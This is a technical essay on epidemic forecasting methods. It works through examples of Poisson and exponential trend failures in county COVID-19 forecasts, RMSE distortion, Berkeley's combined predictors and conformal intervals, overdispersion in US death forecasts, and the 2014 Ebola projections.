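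Köll and colleagues recommend a bias-reducing adjustment, which always gave finite estimates in their simulations. In Poisson regression, it amounts to adding a small fraction of a case to each observation, which totals one extra case over the whole window when the model has two coefficients. For the county with eight zeros and a 1, the adjusted fit grows by a factor of 1.75 a day and predicts 44 cases seven days ahead. That is probably still far too high, but a health department could recognise it as a bad forecast rather than a computing error.

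### Seven zeros, then 1, then 10

A finite slope can be almost as harmful. Suppose a county's total is zero for seven days, then 1, then 10, perhaps because of an outbreak in a nursing home. Poisson regression now has a best-fitting slope, which can be calculated by hand.

The best fit satisfies two conditions. The fitted counts must add up to the observed ones, which here sum to 11. They must also add up to the same sum when each is multiplied by its distance from the last day, which here gives 1·1 + 0·10 = 1. Write M for the fitted count on the last day and q for the daily growth factor. Going back in time, the fitted counts are M, M/q, M/q² and so on, and the ones from more than a few days back are so small that the series can run on forever. The two sums are then

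M·q/(q − 1) = 11 and M·q/(q − 1)² = 1

Dividing the first by the second gives q − 1 = 11, so q = 12, and M = 10.08. The fitted curve passes close to all nine points, with values of 0.07 on day 7, 0.84 on day 8 and 10.08 on day 9. But it multiplies by 12 every day, so it predicts 121 cases on day 10, 1,452 on day 11 and 17,418 on day 12. For day 16 it predicts 10.08·12⁷, or about 361 million cases, more than the population of the United States. The linear trend fitted to the same nine numbers predicts 9 cases for day 16.

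The zeros make the curve steep. Each one adds −μ to the quantity being maximised, so the fit improves when the curve is close to zero on all seven days. To then reach 10 on day 9, the curve has to rise very fast.

For a window of seven zeros followed by two positive totals, the same algebra gives a daily factor equal to 2 plus the ratio of the last total to the one before. Totals of 1 and 2 give a factor of 4 and a forecast of about 37,000 cases a week ahead. Totals of 1 and 1, where the county found a single case and then no more, give a factor of 3 and a forecast of about 2,900.

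That single case distorts the forecasts for several days. On the day it appears, the slope has no finite value. If the county reports no further cases, the seven-day forecasts made on the next three days are about 2,900, 180 and 45. Fitting the curve to cumulative counts makes this worse, because the total stays at 1.

The bias-reducing adjustment helps much less here. With totals of 1 and 10, it lowers the daily factor from 12 to 7.7, but the forecast is still about 16 million.

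### One county can decide the average

If the forecast for one county is wrong by E and the forecasts for the other 3,103 are perfect, the RMSE is E divided by 55.7, the square root of 3,104. A single county that is wrong by about 55,700 therefore produces an RMSE of 1,000. The RMSE would be about the same if 31 counties were each wrong by 10,000, or if all 3,104 were wrong by 1,000.

The table then averages 119 of these daily figures. An error of 6.6 million for one county on one date would lift the average to 1,000, even if every other forecast were perfect. The forecast of 361 million would lift it to about 54,500. One error that large among the 369,376 county forecasts the study made per method at each horizon is enough for the table to show ">1000".

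The table's first column, for day 1, helps separate the possible causes. A county that goes from 0 to 1 to 10 gets a forecast of 121 for the next day, which barely affects the average. One such error can explain the entries for days 6 and 7, but these errors would have to be extremely common to explain day 1. A slope with no finite best value can easily explain day 1. If the software stopped at a slope of 20 per day for one county on one date, the average one-day error would be about 73,000.

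The one-day-ahead errors for deaths are also too large to come from a trend that merely continued too long. An average RMSE of 1,000 deaths means that the errors in all counties added up to at least 55,700 on an average date, while the whole country had 186,125 deaths by September 6, according to *A machine learning and clustering-based approach for county-level COVID-19 analysis* (Nicholson, Beattie and colleagues, 2022). The paper also describes a more ordinary overshoot from that spring. On April 10, Oklahoma's health department used a structured model to forecast 9,300 cases and 469 deaths by May 1, about 2.5 and 2 times the actual totals of 3,748 and 230.

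Non-existent slopes are therefore the most likely explanation, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. A failure in the fitting program or a large correction to a county's data could also produce enormous errors.

### What the RMSE leaves out

The entry ">1000" could stand for an error of 1,001 or one many orders of magnitude larger. It also doesn't show how often the exponential trend failed. The trend may have been poor in most counties, or it may have beaten the straight line in 3,103 of them and had an enormous error in one.

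The median error would have distinguished these cases. If the exponential trend missed by 5 cases in 3,103 counties and by 361 million in one, its median error would be 5 and its RMSE about 6.5 million. The share of counties in which each method came closest would have been just as informative. Wang and colleagues computed one measure of this kind, but only for STEM. STEM's 95% bands for cumulative deaths contained the reported figure in 97% of counties one day ahead, 92% at seven days and 79% at 30 days. This measure weights every county equally, so one extreme forecast has little effect on it.

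Results by county size would have shown whether the failures come from places with few cases, as the reconstruction suggests. Lopez and colleagues later divided the counties into five equal groups by population and found that most models did worse against the flat baseline in smaller counties. A growth-rate model from Los Alamos National Laboratory beat the baseline for the country and for the states but did worse than it in the smaller counties.

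A third option is to cap the forecast at the county's population, since a cumulative count cannot exceed the number of residents. In a county of 10,000 people, the forecast of 361 million would become 10,000, and the county would add at most 180 to the RMSE on its date and 1.5 to the average over all dates. In large counties, where the population is too high to be a useful cap, a limit on growth works better. If the forecaster allows no doubling time shorter than two days, a total of 10 becomes 113 after a week. Either limit would have taken one line of code and made the exponential trend a fairer baseline.

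Large counties distort the comparison between the other three methods as well. Nicholson and colleagues found that by September 6, 2020, 12 counties had more than 20% of all US cases, an average of over 100,000 each. A 2% error in a county with 100,000 cases is 2,000 cases, which adds as much to the sum of squares as errors of 100 in 400 smaller counties. Errors of 2,500 in 12 counties would produce the line's day-7 RMSE of 155 even if the line were exactly right everywhere else. STEM's advantage at day 7 is so small that the line would match it if one of those errors fell from 2,500 to 2,360. The RMSEs in the table therefore depend much more on errors in places like Los Angeles and Miami than on errors in the typical county.

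*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, which scored forecasts of hospital admissions for CDC's influenza challenge, left national forecasts out of most summary scores because they can dominate the total. As a further precaution, it repeated the analysis on logged counts.

### When a simple curve should work

In April 2021, Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Modeling and Forecasting COVID-19* that early in an outbreak, when cases are rare, a simple exponential curve "may be more accurate and stable than many complex models". This advice is hard to reconcile with these results. In their county study, they reported the opposite, that a more complex model was necessary at the beginning of the pandemic and a simpler one was enough as it expanded, until the pattern changed again in mid-July. The county study doesn't give errors by date, so readers cannot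 use it to check either statement.

The advice is reasonable for a city with a few dozen cases a day and a steady trend, such as the invented city with nine counts from 20 to 50. It fails for a county with one case, because data that are almost all zeros are not enough to estimate two parameters. A forecaster who wants to keep the exponential curve there can estimate the growth rate from many counties together, as a group at Berkeley did for deaths in the same year.

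## County death forecasts at Berkeley: pooling and combining trend models

Bin Yu's group at Berkeley needed forecasts for every county, including those with few deaths. In March 2020 the group answered a call for data expertise from Response4Life, a non-profit distributing protective equipment to hospitals. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (Altieri, Yu and colleagues, 2020) forecasts each county's cumulative deaths up to 14 days ahead and tests the forecasts on the period from March 22 to June 20. It divides each county's predicted deaths among its hospitals in proportion to staff numbers. In *COVID-19 Data Repository and County-level Death Count Prediction in the US*, Yu (2020) judged a one-week horizon adequate for supplying protective equipment.

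### Five predictors

Two of the group's five predictors are the trend models from the county study with errors above 1,000, but with shorter training windows. They are called "separate" because, as in that study, each county's fit uses only its own data. The separate exponential predictor fits a Poisson regression to a county's last five daily totals, and the separate linear predictor fits a straight line to the last four. For the exponential predictor, the group also tried negative binomial regression, which allows for overdispersion.

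Health departments report deaths differently on weekdays and weekends, as Yu notes, so a reporting pattern can easily look like a change in growth over a window of four or five days.

The shared exponential predictor drops the calendar. With D for the cumulative number of deaths, it has the form

log E(D today) = β₀ + β₁·log(D yesterday)

and all counties have the same β₀ and β₁. If β₁ is exactly 1, this is ordinary exponential growth, with β₀ as the growth rate and yesterday's total as the starting point. If β₁ is a little below 1, growth is sub-exponential. To look further ahead, the forecaster feeds each day's prediction back into the formula, as with STEM in the county study.

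Yesterday's total lines the counties up by how far their epidemics have progressed. Calendar time would be a poor variable to share, because the epidemic reached Seattle and rural Kansas at different times. Using yesterday's total also means the forecast starts from the latest count, as STEM's and EM's did.

Suppose a county's last five totals are 12, 12, 13, 15 and 18 deaths. The separate exponential has a growth rate of 0.108 per day, and the separate line adds 2 deaths a day. For the shared predictor, take the invented values β₀ = 0.08 and β₁ = 0.99. A total of 18 deaths then grows by 5.2% a day, and a total of 1,000 by 1.1%. Now suppose two of the deaths reach the health department a day late, so the last total is 16.

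| Predicted total | Last total 18: 7 days | Last total 18: 14 days | Last total 16: 7 days | Last total 16: 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate exponential | 36.5 | 77.5 | 28.0 | 49.5 |
| Separate linear | 31.5 | 45.5 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Shared exponential | 25.5 | 35.2 | 22.8 | 31.8 |

The two late reports lower the 14-day forecast by 28 deaths in the separate exponential model and by about 3 in the shared one. In the separate model, they change both the starting level and the slope, and the error in the slope compounds for two weeks. In the shared model, they change only the starting level, because the slope comes from thousands of daily totals in other counties.

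The drawback, as with the national EM regression, is that two counties with 18 deaths get the same forecast whatever their recent trends. The hardest-hit places also have more influence on the shared coefficients, because Poisson regression gives more weight to observations with larger expected counts. A total of 1,000 gets about a hundred times as much weight as a total of 10.

The other two predictors add information that can help distinguish such counties. The expanded shared predictor includes the county's recorded cases and the cases and deaths in neighbouring counties. Cases are useful because they tend to rise before deaths. But next week's cases aren't yet known when forecasting a week ahead, so the model has to use older figures, and the further ahead the forecast, the older they are.

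The demographic predictor adds characteristics such as the age of the population and the numbers of hospitals and intensive-care beds. These hardly change within a few weeks, so they effectively raise or lower each county's growth rate by a fixed amount. If β₁ is close to 1, the overshoot formula applies, and an adjustment that is 0.02 per day too high makes the 14-day forecast about 32% too high.

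### Safeguards

If a county has fewer than three days of data, or if its total hasn't changed over the window, Altieri and colleagues use the latest count as the forecast. This flat baseline for the cumulative total predicts no further deaths. It also handles the worst case from the county study, where a county reports its first event on the last day of the window and so has no finite slope. The forecast for that county is then 1.

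A county that passes the threshold with erratic data can still get a forecast that is far too high. Suppose its first three totals are 1, 10 and 10. Poisson regression gives fitted values of 3, 6 and 12, which double every day. (These values meet the regression's two conditions: they have the same sum as the data, 21, and the same difference between the last and first values, 9.) The forecast is then 12·2⁷ = 1,536 deaths in a week and 196,608 in two weeks, more than the whole country had recorded by early September. The fallback doesn't apply, because the county has three days of data and its total has changed.

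A second rule keeps the cumulative forecast from falling. Without it, trend models can predict a fall even when deaths are rising. If the last five totals are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, the separate exponential smooths out the final jump and predicts 19.4 for the next day. The rule raises this to 20. The shared predictor also needs the rule if β₁ is below 1. With the invented coefficients, its growth reaches zero at about 2,980 deaths, and above that level it would predict a falling county total.

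The rule holds for deaths but not always for the data, because health departments sometimes revise their totals downwards. Yu lists such revisions among the problems in the group's sources. Neither safeguard limits how fast a forecast can rise, so the separate exponential still has no protection against a steep but finite slope.

### Weighting by recent accuracy

The group combined predictors into a weighted average called CLEP (Combined Linear and Exponential Predictors). Each county has its own weights, which change every day. Yu traces the method to a 2002 paper on audio coding, in which she and her co-authors combined several predictions of a sound signal.

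A predictor's weight depends on its errors over the past seven days, with a forgetting factor of 0.5, so an error counts half as much with each day that passes. If e₁ is the latest error, e₂ the one before and so on, the weight is proportional to

exp[−c·(e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + … + e₇/64)]

where c sets how sharply the weights react. The forecaster divides the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.

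Each error is the difference between the square roots of the forecast and the observed total. Without the square roots, the exponential function would penalize errors much too heavily in large counties. If c is 1, a predictor that missed by 20 deaths more than another on the latest day would get a weight about 500 million times smaller. In a county with 400 deaths, a miss of 20 is only 5%, and on the square-root scale it is about 0.5.

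Here is a county with three days of forecasts to compare, again with c = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| | Three days ago | Two days ago | Yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded total | 100 | 121 | 144 |
| Linear forecast | 90 | 110 | 121 |
| Error on square-root scale | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Exponential forecast | 110 | 132 | 156 |
| Error on square-root scale | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The discounted sum is 1.00 + 0.51/2 + 0.51/4 = 1.38 for the linear predictor and 0.86 for the exponential one. The exponentials of minus these sums are 0.25 and 0.42, so the weights are 37% and 63%. If the linear predictor forecasts 170 deaths for next week and the exponential one forecasts 230, the combined forecast is 0.37·170 + 0.63·230 = 208. If 200 deaths are recorded, each predictor misses by 30 and the combination by 8.

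The forgetting factor lets the weights adjust as the epidemic changes. The exponential predictor gains weight when growth is fast, and the linear one gains weight when growth slows. An error's influence halves every day, so the latest two days supply about three quarters of the total and the weights can change quickly. But the weights can react only to past errors, which is why the Forecast Hub combinations that favored recently successful models performed poorly when waves turned.

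### Opposite errors

A weighted average of two forecasts lies between them, so it can be more accurate than both only when the outcome also falls between them. It therefore helps to combine predictors that tend to miss in opposite directions.

When growth is speeding up in absolute numbers but its percentage rate is falling, a straight line tends to run below the data and an exponential curve above it, so averaging the two forecasts can reduce the error. In the invented city with nine days of counts, a simple average misses the actual expected count by 4.5 cases one week ahead, compared with 22 for the line and 13 for the exponential. Two weeks ahead, the average misses by 27, compared with 43 and 97. Four weeks ahead, the exponential forecast is so large that the average is about four times the actual count. The Berkeley forecasts stop at two weeks, before an exponential curve usually becomes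 that inaccurate.

The group's preferred combination uses only two of the five predictors, the separate linear one and the expanded shared exponential one. The three shared predictors are built on the same equation, so they probably make similar errors, and averaging them would gain little. The linear predictor differs from them and adds a trend specific to each county, which they lack.

### How the predictors scored

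For each day, Altieri and colleagues computed each predictor's mean absolute error over the counties that had at least 10 deaths, at horizons of 3, 5, 7 and 14 days. They summarised these daily errors by their 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. Errors grew with the horizon. The separate exponential did badly, and the combination of the linear and expanded shared predictors did better than either kind of trend alone.

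This test is gentler than the one in the county study because it uses absolute rather than squared errors and includes only counties with at least 10 deaths. The county that went from 1 to 10 deaths could still decide a day's result. If 500 counties qualify, the separate exponential's miss of 196,598 deaths in that county raises its mean absolute error to at least 393.

Summarizing the errors by percentiles reduces the effect of extreme errors even further. The test period has 91 days, so about nine of them lie above the 90th percentile. A predictor could make enormous errors on any eight days without much effect on its three published figures, whereas one such day would greatly raise an average over the whole period. The separate exponential still scored badly, so its large errors can't have been confined to a handful of days.

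The median error describes the forecast on an ordinary day. An organisation that ships equipment every week also needs the 90th percentile, because it has to know whether the errors on bad days are twice as large or a hundred times as large. Neither number shows how the errors are divided between a few large counties and many small ones.

### Intervals from the last five errors

To express uncertainty, the group uses its recent forecast errors instead of the Poisson assumption. It calculates each past error as a percentage of the forecast, then uses the largest of the last five at the same horizon as the margin on either side of the new forecast. The group calls this interval a Maximum (absolute) Error Prediction Interval, or MEPI.

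In Yu's example of forecasts made five days ahead, the errors for April 16 to 20 were 3.3%, 6.5%, 9.6%, 12.6% and 5.5%. The interval for April 25 was the forecast plus or minus 12.6%, the largest of those errors. The actual error was 8.8%, so the count fell inside the interval.

The theory behind the method, conformal prediction, requires the six errors (five past and one future) to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The future error is then the largest of the six with probability 1/6, so the interval should contain the outcome at least 5/6 of the time, or 83%. The method requires no assumption about the distribution of deaths and works with any predictor.

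Yu checked exchangeability by ranking the six errors from 1 to 6 in many cases. The average ranks were around 3.5, as they should be if no position tends to have larger errors. Averages like these don't rule out errors that drift upwards for a time and downwards later. In Yu's own example, the first four errors rise every day. An interval based on the first three would have had a margin of 9.6%, too narrow for the fourth error of 12.6%. Successive five-day forecasts share most of the days they cover, so a change in the trend affects several of them in a row.

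The delay grows with the forecast horizon. For a 14-day forecast, the latest five errors come from forecasts made 14 to 18 days ago. If the epidemic has turned since then, the interval reflects how well the method worked before the turn.

Altieri and colleagues report observed coverage of more than 94% at two weeks, averaged across counties, which is higher than the theoretical guarantee. Part of the excess probably comes from counties where the death total barely changed. If the total doesn't change at all, a forecast of no change is exactly right, and even an interval of zero width contains the outcome. Averaging over counties also gives a county with few new deaths as much weight as a large one in the middle of its wave.

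High coverage of a cumulative total is weak evidence that a model forecasts new deaths well, and new deaths determine next week's need for supplies. Suppose a county has had 200 deaths and the forecast total for next week is 220, with a margin of 12.6%. The interval runs from 192 to 248. The total can't fall, so the forecast of 20 new deaths has a range of 0 to 48.

The method also depends on accurate data. The group's website collected counts, ran the predictors and published the results automatically, and it did not detect that a figure of 1,525 for King County, Washington, on May 21 was an error. A wrong total like this stays in the linear predictor's window for four days and the exponential predictor's for five, and the large forecast error it causes can also widen the intervals for five days. Yu concluded that people should check the system's output.

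## US COVID-19 deaths to 1 June 2020: what the Poisson variance leaves out

The Berkeley group based its intervals on recent forecast errors. Forecasters more often derive the interval from the model, which is easy under the Poisson assumption because the variance equals the expected count. Kim, Lieberman and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction Regions for Poisson and Over-Dispersed Poisson Regression Models*, used this approach to forecast total US COVID-19 deaths on June 1 from the daily figures through May 15, 2020, when the total was 85,906. The Poisson intervals were much too narrow.

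### The curve and its forecast

By mid-May daily deaths had risen steeply and begun to fall, so a log-linear trend could not describe the whole series. Kim and colleagues kept the logarithm and the Poisson assumption but replaced the straight line with a fifth-degree polynomial in the day number t:

log E(deaths on day t) = θ₀ + θ₁·t + θ₂·t² + θ₃·t³ + θ₄·t⁴ + θ₅·t⁵ + weekday effect

The weekday effect allows for delays in reporting, which made Sunday's figures the lowest and Wednesday's the highest. The model has 12 coefficients and is fitted to the 76 daily counts from March 1. Kim and colleagues forecast the deaths for each of the next 17 days and added them to the 85,906 already recorded.

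Kim and colleagues chose the degree of the polynomial with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures misfit and adds 2 points for each coefficient. Lower scores are better. The straight line scored 40,751, the cubic 5,117 and the fifth-degree curve 4,890. Eighth- and ninth-degree curves scored lower still, but the team rejected them because their predictions were highly unstable.

A fifth-degree curve can also be unstable. With the 76 days rescaled to run from −1 to 1, June 1 falls at 1.45, and 1.45 to the fifth power is about 6.5. An error of 0.1 in the fifth-power coefficient changes the fitted counts by at most about 10% within the data but nearly doubles the forecast for June 1.

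The model forecast a total of 96,876 deaths, 7% below the recorded total of 104,383. Its forecast of new deaths was 41% too low, with 10,970 predicted and 18,477 recorded. A flat baseline would have been too high. Deaths averaged 1,694 a day in the week to May 11, and 17 more days at that pace would have brought the total to about 114,700.

### How narrow the Poisson interval is

Kim and colleagues built a 99.7% interval for each of the 17 days, then added up the lower ends and the upper ends to get a region for the total. If the model is right, this region contains the actual total at least 95% of the time, because all 17 days would hardly ever be at the edge of their intervals together.

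Kim and colleagues do not report a Poisson region for the June 1 total, but the part that comes from counting noise can be calculated. A sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson, so 10,970 expected deaths have a standard deviation of 105. The 95% interval is plus or minus 205, from about 96,670 to 97,080. The recorded total was more than 70 standard deviations above the forecast. Adding the ends of the daily intervals, as they did, would have widened the interval to at most 1,280 on either side.

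The problem was visible before June, because too many of the daily counts fell outside the Poisson intervals for the 76 days already observed.

The Poisson standard deviation is the square root of the mean, so relative to the mean it shrinks as 1/√mean:

| Expected count | 25 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% Poisson interval | ±39% | ±20% | ±6% | ±2% |

Poisson noise limits the accuracy of any forecast of small counts, but for large counts it is tiny compared with uncertainty about the trend. An error of 0.02 per day in the growth rate changes a 14-day forecast by 32%. An error of 0.0014 per day changes it by 2%, which is as large as the Poisson margin around a forecast of 10,000. A forecaster who publishes that margin is in effect claiming to know the average growth rate over the next two weeks to within 0.0014 per day.

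### Counting noise, slope error and a change in the trend

A trend forecast can go wrong because daily counts scatter around the trend, because the forecaster estimated the slope from a few noisy days, or because the trend changes after the last observation. The simplest Poisson interval accounts only for the scatter. Kim and colleagues' intervals also account for error in the fitted curve. In one simulated example, they fitted a cubic curve to 30 points and predicted a point far outside the range of the data. The interval with counting noise alone ran from 257 to 323, while the interval that included uncertainty in the curve ran from 0 to 1,100. The simulated count was below 50, so only the wider interval contained it.

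Overdispersed models raise the variance, and the two most common ones do it differently. With μ for the expected count,

quasi-Poisson: Var(C) = φ·μ

negative binomial: Var(C) = μ + μ²/k

The quasi-Poisson model multiplies the Poisson variance by a constant φ. To estimate φ, the forecaster divides each squared error by its fitted count, adds the results, and divides the sum by the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The negative binomial model multiplies each day's expected count by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 1/k, so a smaller k means more scatter. This factor could represent the effect of a reporting backlog or a local outbreak.

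The difference between the quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models matters most for large counts. Under the quasi-Poisson model, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean still shrinks as 1/√mean, but it starts higher than under the Poisson model. Under the negative binomial model, this ratio never falls below 1/√k, however large the count.

Kim and colleagues use a close relative of the negative binomial model. They multiply the Poisson count, not its mean, by the random factor. With ξ in the role of k, the variance has two parts. The Poisson scatter, enlarged by the factor, contributes λ·(1 + 1/ξ), where λ is the expected count. The variation of the factor itself contributes λ²/ξ. Together they give

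Var(C) = λ·[1 + (1 + λ)/ξ]

The estimate of ξ was 16.89. On a day with 1,500 expected deaths, this makes the variance about 90 times the Poisson value and the standard deviation 367 instead of 39. Even for very large counts, the standard deviation stays at 24% of the mean.

Suppose a country has had a steady 1,500 deaths a day, and a forecaster fits a log-linear trend to the last nine days to predict the count two weeks ahead. The table shows the range that each source of error produces on its own. The first two rows are 95% ranges, and the last assumes that the growth rate rises or falls by 0.05 per day.

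| Source of error | Poisson variance | Variance with ξ = 16.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter of the daily count | 1,424 to 1,576 | 780 to 2,220 |
| Error in the fitted slope | 1,370 to 1,640 | 630 to 3,570 |
| Change in the growth rate | 745 to 3,020 | 745 to 3,020 |

The overdispersed models widen the range for scatter directly. They also widen the range for the slope, because noisier counts are weaker evidence about the trend. They have no term for a change in the growth rate after the last observation, so that row is the same in both columns, and neither model's interval accounts for such a change.

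Overdispersion can hide a badly chosen curve. Kim and colleagues note that the excess scatter could mean noisier data, a wrong curve, or both. If the curve is wrong, ξ absorbs some of its past errors, but the model treats them as independent from day to day. Independent errors largely cancel in a sum, whereas the errors after a trend changes mostly have the same sign and add up. If the 10,970 forecast deaths are spread evenly over the 17 days, the daily scatter gives the sum a standard deviation of only about 660, and the recorded total was 11 standard deviations above the forecast.

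The Poisson assumption also made the fifth-degree curve look better supported than it was. Moving from the cubic to the fifth degree lowered the misfit part of the AIC by 232, far more than the penalty of 4 for two extra coefficients. But on an average day, with 1,130 deaths, the variance was about 68 times the Poisson value, which inflates differences in misfit by roughly the same factor. Dividing 232 by 68 gives 3.4, which is less than the penalty, so the cubic is slightly better supported.

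### A region from 86,157 to 118,323

With the larger variance, the 95% region for the June 1 total ran from 86,157 to 118,323, which included the recorded total of 104,383. The region corresponds to between 251 and 32,417 new deaths, or 15 to 1,900 a day. The country had been losing about 1,700 people a day, so the region covered nearly every outcome from the end of the epidemic to a slight worsening.

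Most of the gap between the forecast and its upper limit comes from uncertainty about the curve. The published upper limit is 21,447 deaths above the forecast, whereas adding up the upper ends of daily intervals based on daily scatter alone would put it about 8,000 above. The lower limit is closer to the forecast because a daily count cannot fall below zero.

Kim and colleagues repeated the forecast with data ending on each day from May 15 to May 31. All 17 forecasts of the June 1 total were too low. The first was 96,876 and the last was 104,344, results that Kim and colleagues describe as fairly stable. The region around the forecast contained the recorded total 15 times. It fell short with data through May 26 and May 27, when its upper limits were 103,863 and 102,651. The regions had narrowed as June 1 approached, while the curve was still falling too fast. The forecasts share most of their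 data, so they are much weaker evidence than 17 separate tests would be.

The forecasts' stability also depended on their start date, and they became unreasonable when the data ended on May 10 or earlier. Kim and colleagues suspect that sharp swings in reported deaths were the cause. The count rose from 1,252 to 2,144 overnight in early May and fell from 1,624 to 734 a few days later.

### Two forecasts for July 16

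Kim and colleagues then used data through July 2, when their total was 128,062, to forecast the total for July 16. New York had added 3,778 earlier deaths on a single day in April, and New Jersey had added 1,854 in June, so the team made one forecast from the data as reported and another after spreading such corrections over the preceding days.

| | Forecast total | 95% region | Forecast new deaths |
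|---|---|---|---|
| Data as reported | 143,272 | 128,062 to 176,957 | 15,210 |
| Corrections spread out | 146,055 | 128,121 to 185,369 | 17,993 |

The actual death toll is available only from other counts, which may differ slightly from those used for the forecasts. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for July 17 gives 136,753 US deaths. The news agency UNIAN reported 137,419 on the morning of July 16, from the Johns Hopkins University dashboard. Both forecasts of total deaths were 4% to 7% too high, but their forecasts of new deaths were roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times the actual number. The fitted curve had begun to turn upward at the end of the data, and the forecast extended that turn.

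Both regions again contained the outcome. The first runs from no further deaths to about 3,500 a day for two weeks. That range is too wide to tell a hospital planner much, but it reflects how poorly 12 coefficients fitted to past counts determine deaths over the next two weeks.

### Why running totals make intervals too narrow

Kim and colleagues fitted daily deaths because Poisson regression assumes independent observations, and successive running totals are not independent. Many forecasting studies fit the totals anyway, including the county studies by Wang and colleagues and by the Berkeley group. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured how fitting totals affects the stated uncertainty.

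They simulated outbreaks with a model in which transmission was partly random, and added reporting noise at three levels. For each level they generated 500 data sets, each covering 39 weeks. They then fitted a deterministic model, in which transmission has no randomness, first to the weekly counts and then to the running totals, and compared the estimates of the basic reproduction number with the true value.

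Fits to running totals and to weekly counts gave about equally good estimates. Both had considerable errors but little bias, because early in an outbreak the weekly count and the total grow at the same exponential rate. But with running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The fits to totals also greatly underestimated the reporting noise, which the fits to weekly counts recovered correctly.

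As a simpler case, suppose a disease causes 100 new cases a day on average, with Poisson scatter, and a forecaster estimates that rate by fitting a straight line to the cumulative totals on nine consecutive days. Each total includes all the earlier scatter, so the totals drift smoothly and stay close to the fitted line. The fitted slope varies between outbreaks with a standard deviation of 3.7 cases a day, but the usual formula gives a standard error of about 1.1 because it treats the nine errors as independent.

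Longer series make this worse, because the true error of the slope shrinks more slowly than the formula's estimate of it. With 39 totals, the standard error is about 7.5 times too small, and a 99% interval contains the true rate only about a quarter of the time. The match with King and colleagues' 25% is partly coincidence, since their simulated outbreaks were growing and they calculated intervals differently. But dependence between totals is clearly enough to cause a failure of that size.

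King and colleagues point out that a deterministic model's forecast uncertainty grows too slowly with the horizon, even when the model is fitted to weekly counts, because all its randomness is in the reporting. When they applied deterministic and random models to Ebola reports from Sierra Leone, the random model, fitted to weekly counts, gave much wider intervals that expanded with the horizon.

The random model also helped King and colleagues detect a poor fit. For Guinea and Liberia, its simulated outbreaks fluctuated more from week to week than the real reports did, which suggested that the model was wrong. They advise modellers never to fit running totals, which tend to hide this evidence because almost any smooth curve follows a total closely.

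### The case for Poisson regression

Poisson regression can estimate the expected count well even when the Poisson variance is badly wrong. In symbols, the two conditions for the best log-linear trend are

Σ(C − μ) = 0 and Σ t·(C − μ) = 0

where both sums run over all days and μ = exp(a + b·t). These equations contain the expected counts but not the variance. If the true expected counts follow the curve, each difference C − μ averages zero, whatever the scatter, and with enough data the estimates settle on the right values. The variance affects only how fast they settle and how large the standard errors should be.

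Quasi-Poisson regression keeps the Poisson estimates of a and b and multiplies their standard errors by √φ. The documentation of the R package topmodels groups it with "sandwich" standard errors, which estimate the scatter from the observed errors without assuming that it is a fixed multiple of the mean. Kim and colleagues also estimate the curve with the Poisson equations and adjust only the variance. Their forecast of 96,876 deaths, which was 7,507 too low, would therefore have been the same without the adjustment.

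The fitted counts have to add up to the observed ones, which can make a fit look better than it is. When Kim and colleagues fitted their curve to data through June 1, the fitted total was exactly 104,383, the same as the observed total. They point out that this match follows from the equations, so it is not evidence that the curve is right.

Poisson regression can also include days with a count of zero. Kim and colleagues' series has no reported deaths on March 20, between days with 42 and 110, and taking logarithms of the counts would have failed on that day. But in counties with only a few events, the fitted slope can be enormous or have no finite value.

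### When a better variance gives a worse forecast

Negative binomial regression changes the trend as well as the interval, because it weights the days differently. *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression* (Ver Hoef and Boveng, 2007) compares the two models for overdispersed data. For a log-linear trend, a day's weight is proportional to its expected deaths μ in Poisson and quasi-Poisson regression. In negative binomial regression, it is proportional to μ/(1 + μ/k), which levels off as μ grows. With k = 16.89, a day with 2,000 expected deaths gets 2.7 times the weight of a day with 10, instead of 200 times.

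In *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts*, the Berkeley group refitted the separate exponential predictor with negative binomial regression at three settings of the overdispersion parameter. In counties with more than 10 deaths, the mean absolute error was larger than with Poisson regression. The paper doesn't explain why, but the regression weights may account for the difference.

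Suppose a county's cumulative deaths over the last five days are 20, 30, 40, 48 and 54, so growth is slowing. Poisson regression gives more weight to the later, larger totals and estimates a growth rate of 0.229 per day. Negative binomial regression with k = 1 weights the five days almost equally, so the fast early growth counts for more and the estimate rises to 0.245. A week ahead, the Poisson forecast is 286 deaths and the negative binomial forecast is 329. The total grew by 6 on the last day, and a week at that pace would bring it to 96. Both forecasts are probably about three times too high, and the negative binomial forecast is further off even though its variance is more realistic.

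## Ebola in 2014 and mpox in 2022: growth that slowed

In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the largest source of forecast error was a change in the growth rate after the last observation. Counts were in the thousands and analysts had measured the growth rate about right, but a projection from that rate was still 29 times too high. The variance models for US deaths ignore this kind of change.

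### 550,000 cases by January 20

By August 28, 2014, Liberia had reported 1,550 Ebola cases and Sierra Leone 1,117. The cumulative count was doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014) projected for CDC that if trends continued, the two countries together would have about 8,000 cases by September 30 and 550,000 by January 20, 2015. Correcting for unreported cases raised the January figure to 1.4 million.

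Meltzer and colleagues built a structured model in a spreadsheet. It follows people from infection through incubation to the infectious stage and divides patients into three groups. A patient in a treatment unit infects 0.12 others on average, a patient at home with precautions and a safe burial 0.18, and a patient at home without them 1.8. They adjusted the share of patients in each group, the infection risks and the number of imported cases until the model's totals matched the reported ones, and checked the match by eye. The match was very close, with 1,552 cases for Liberia and 1,112 for Sierra Leone.

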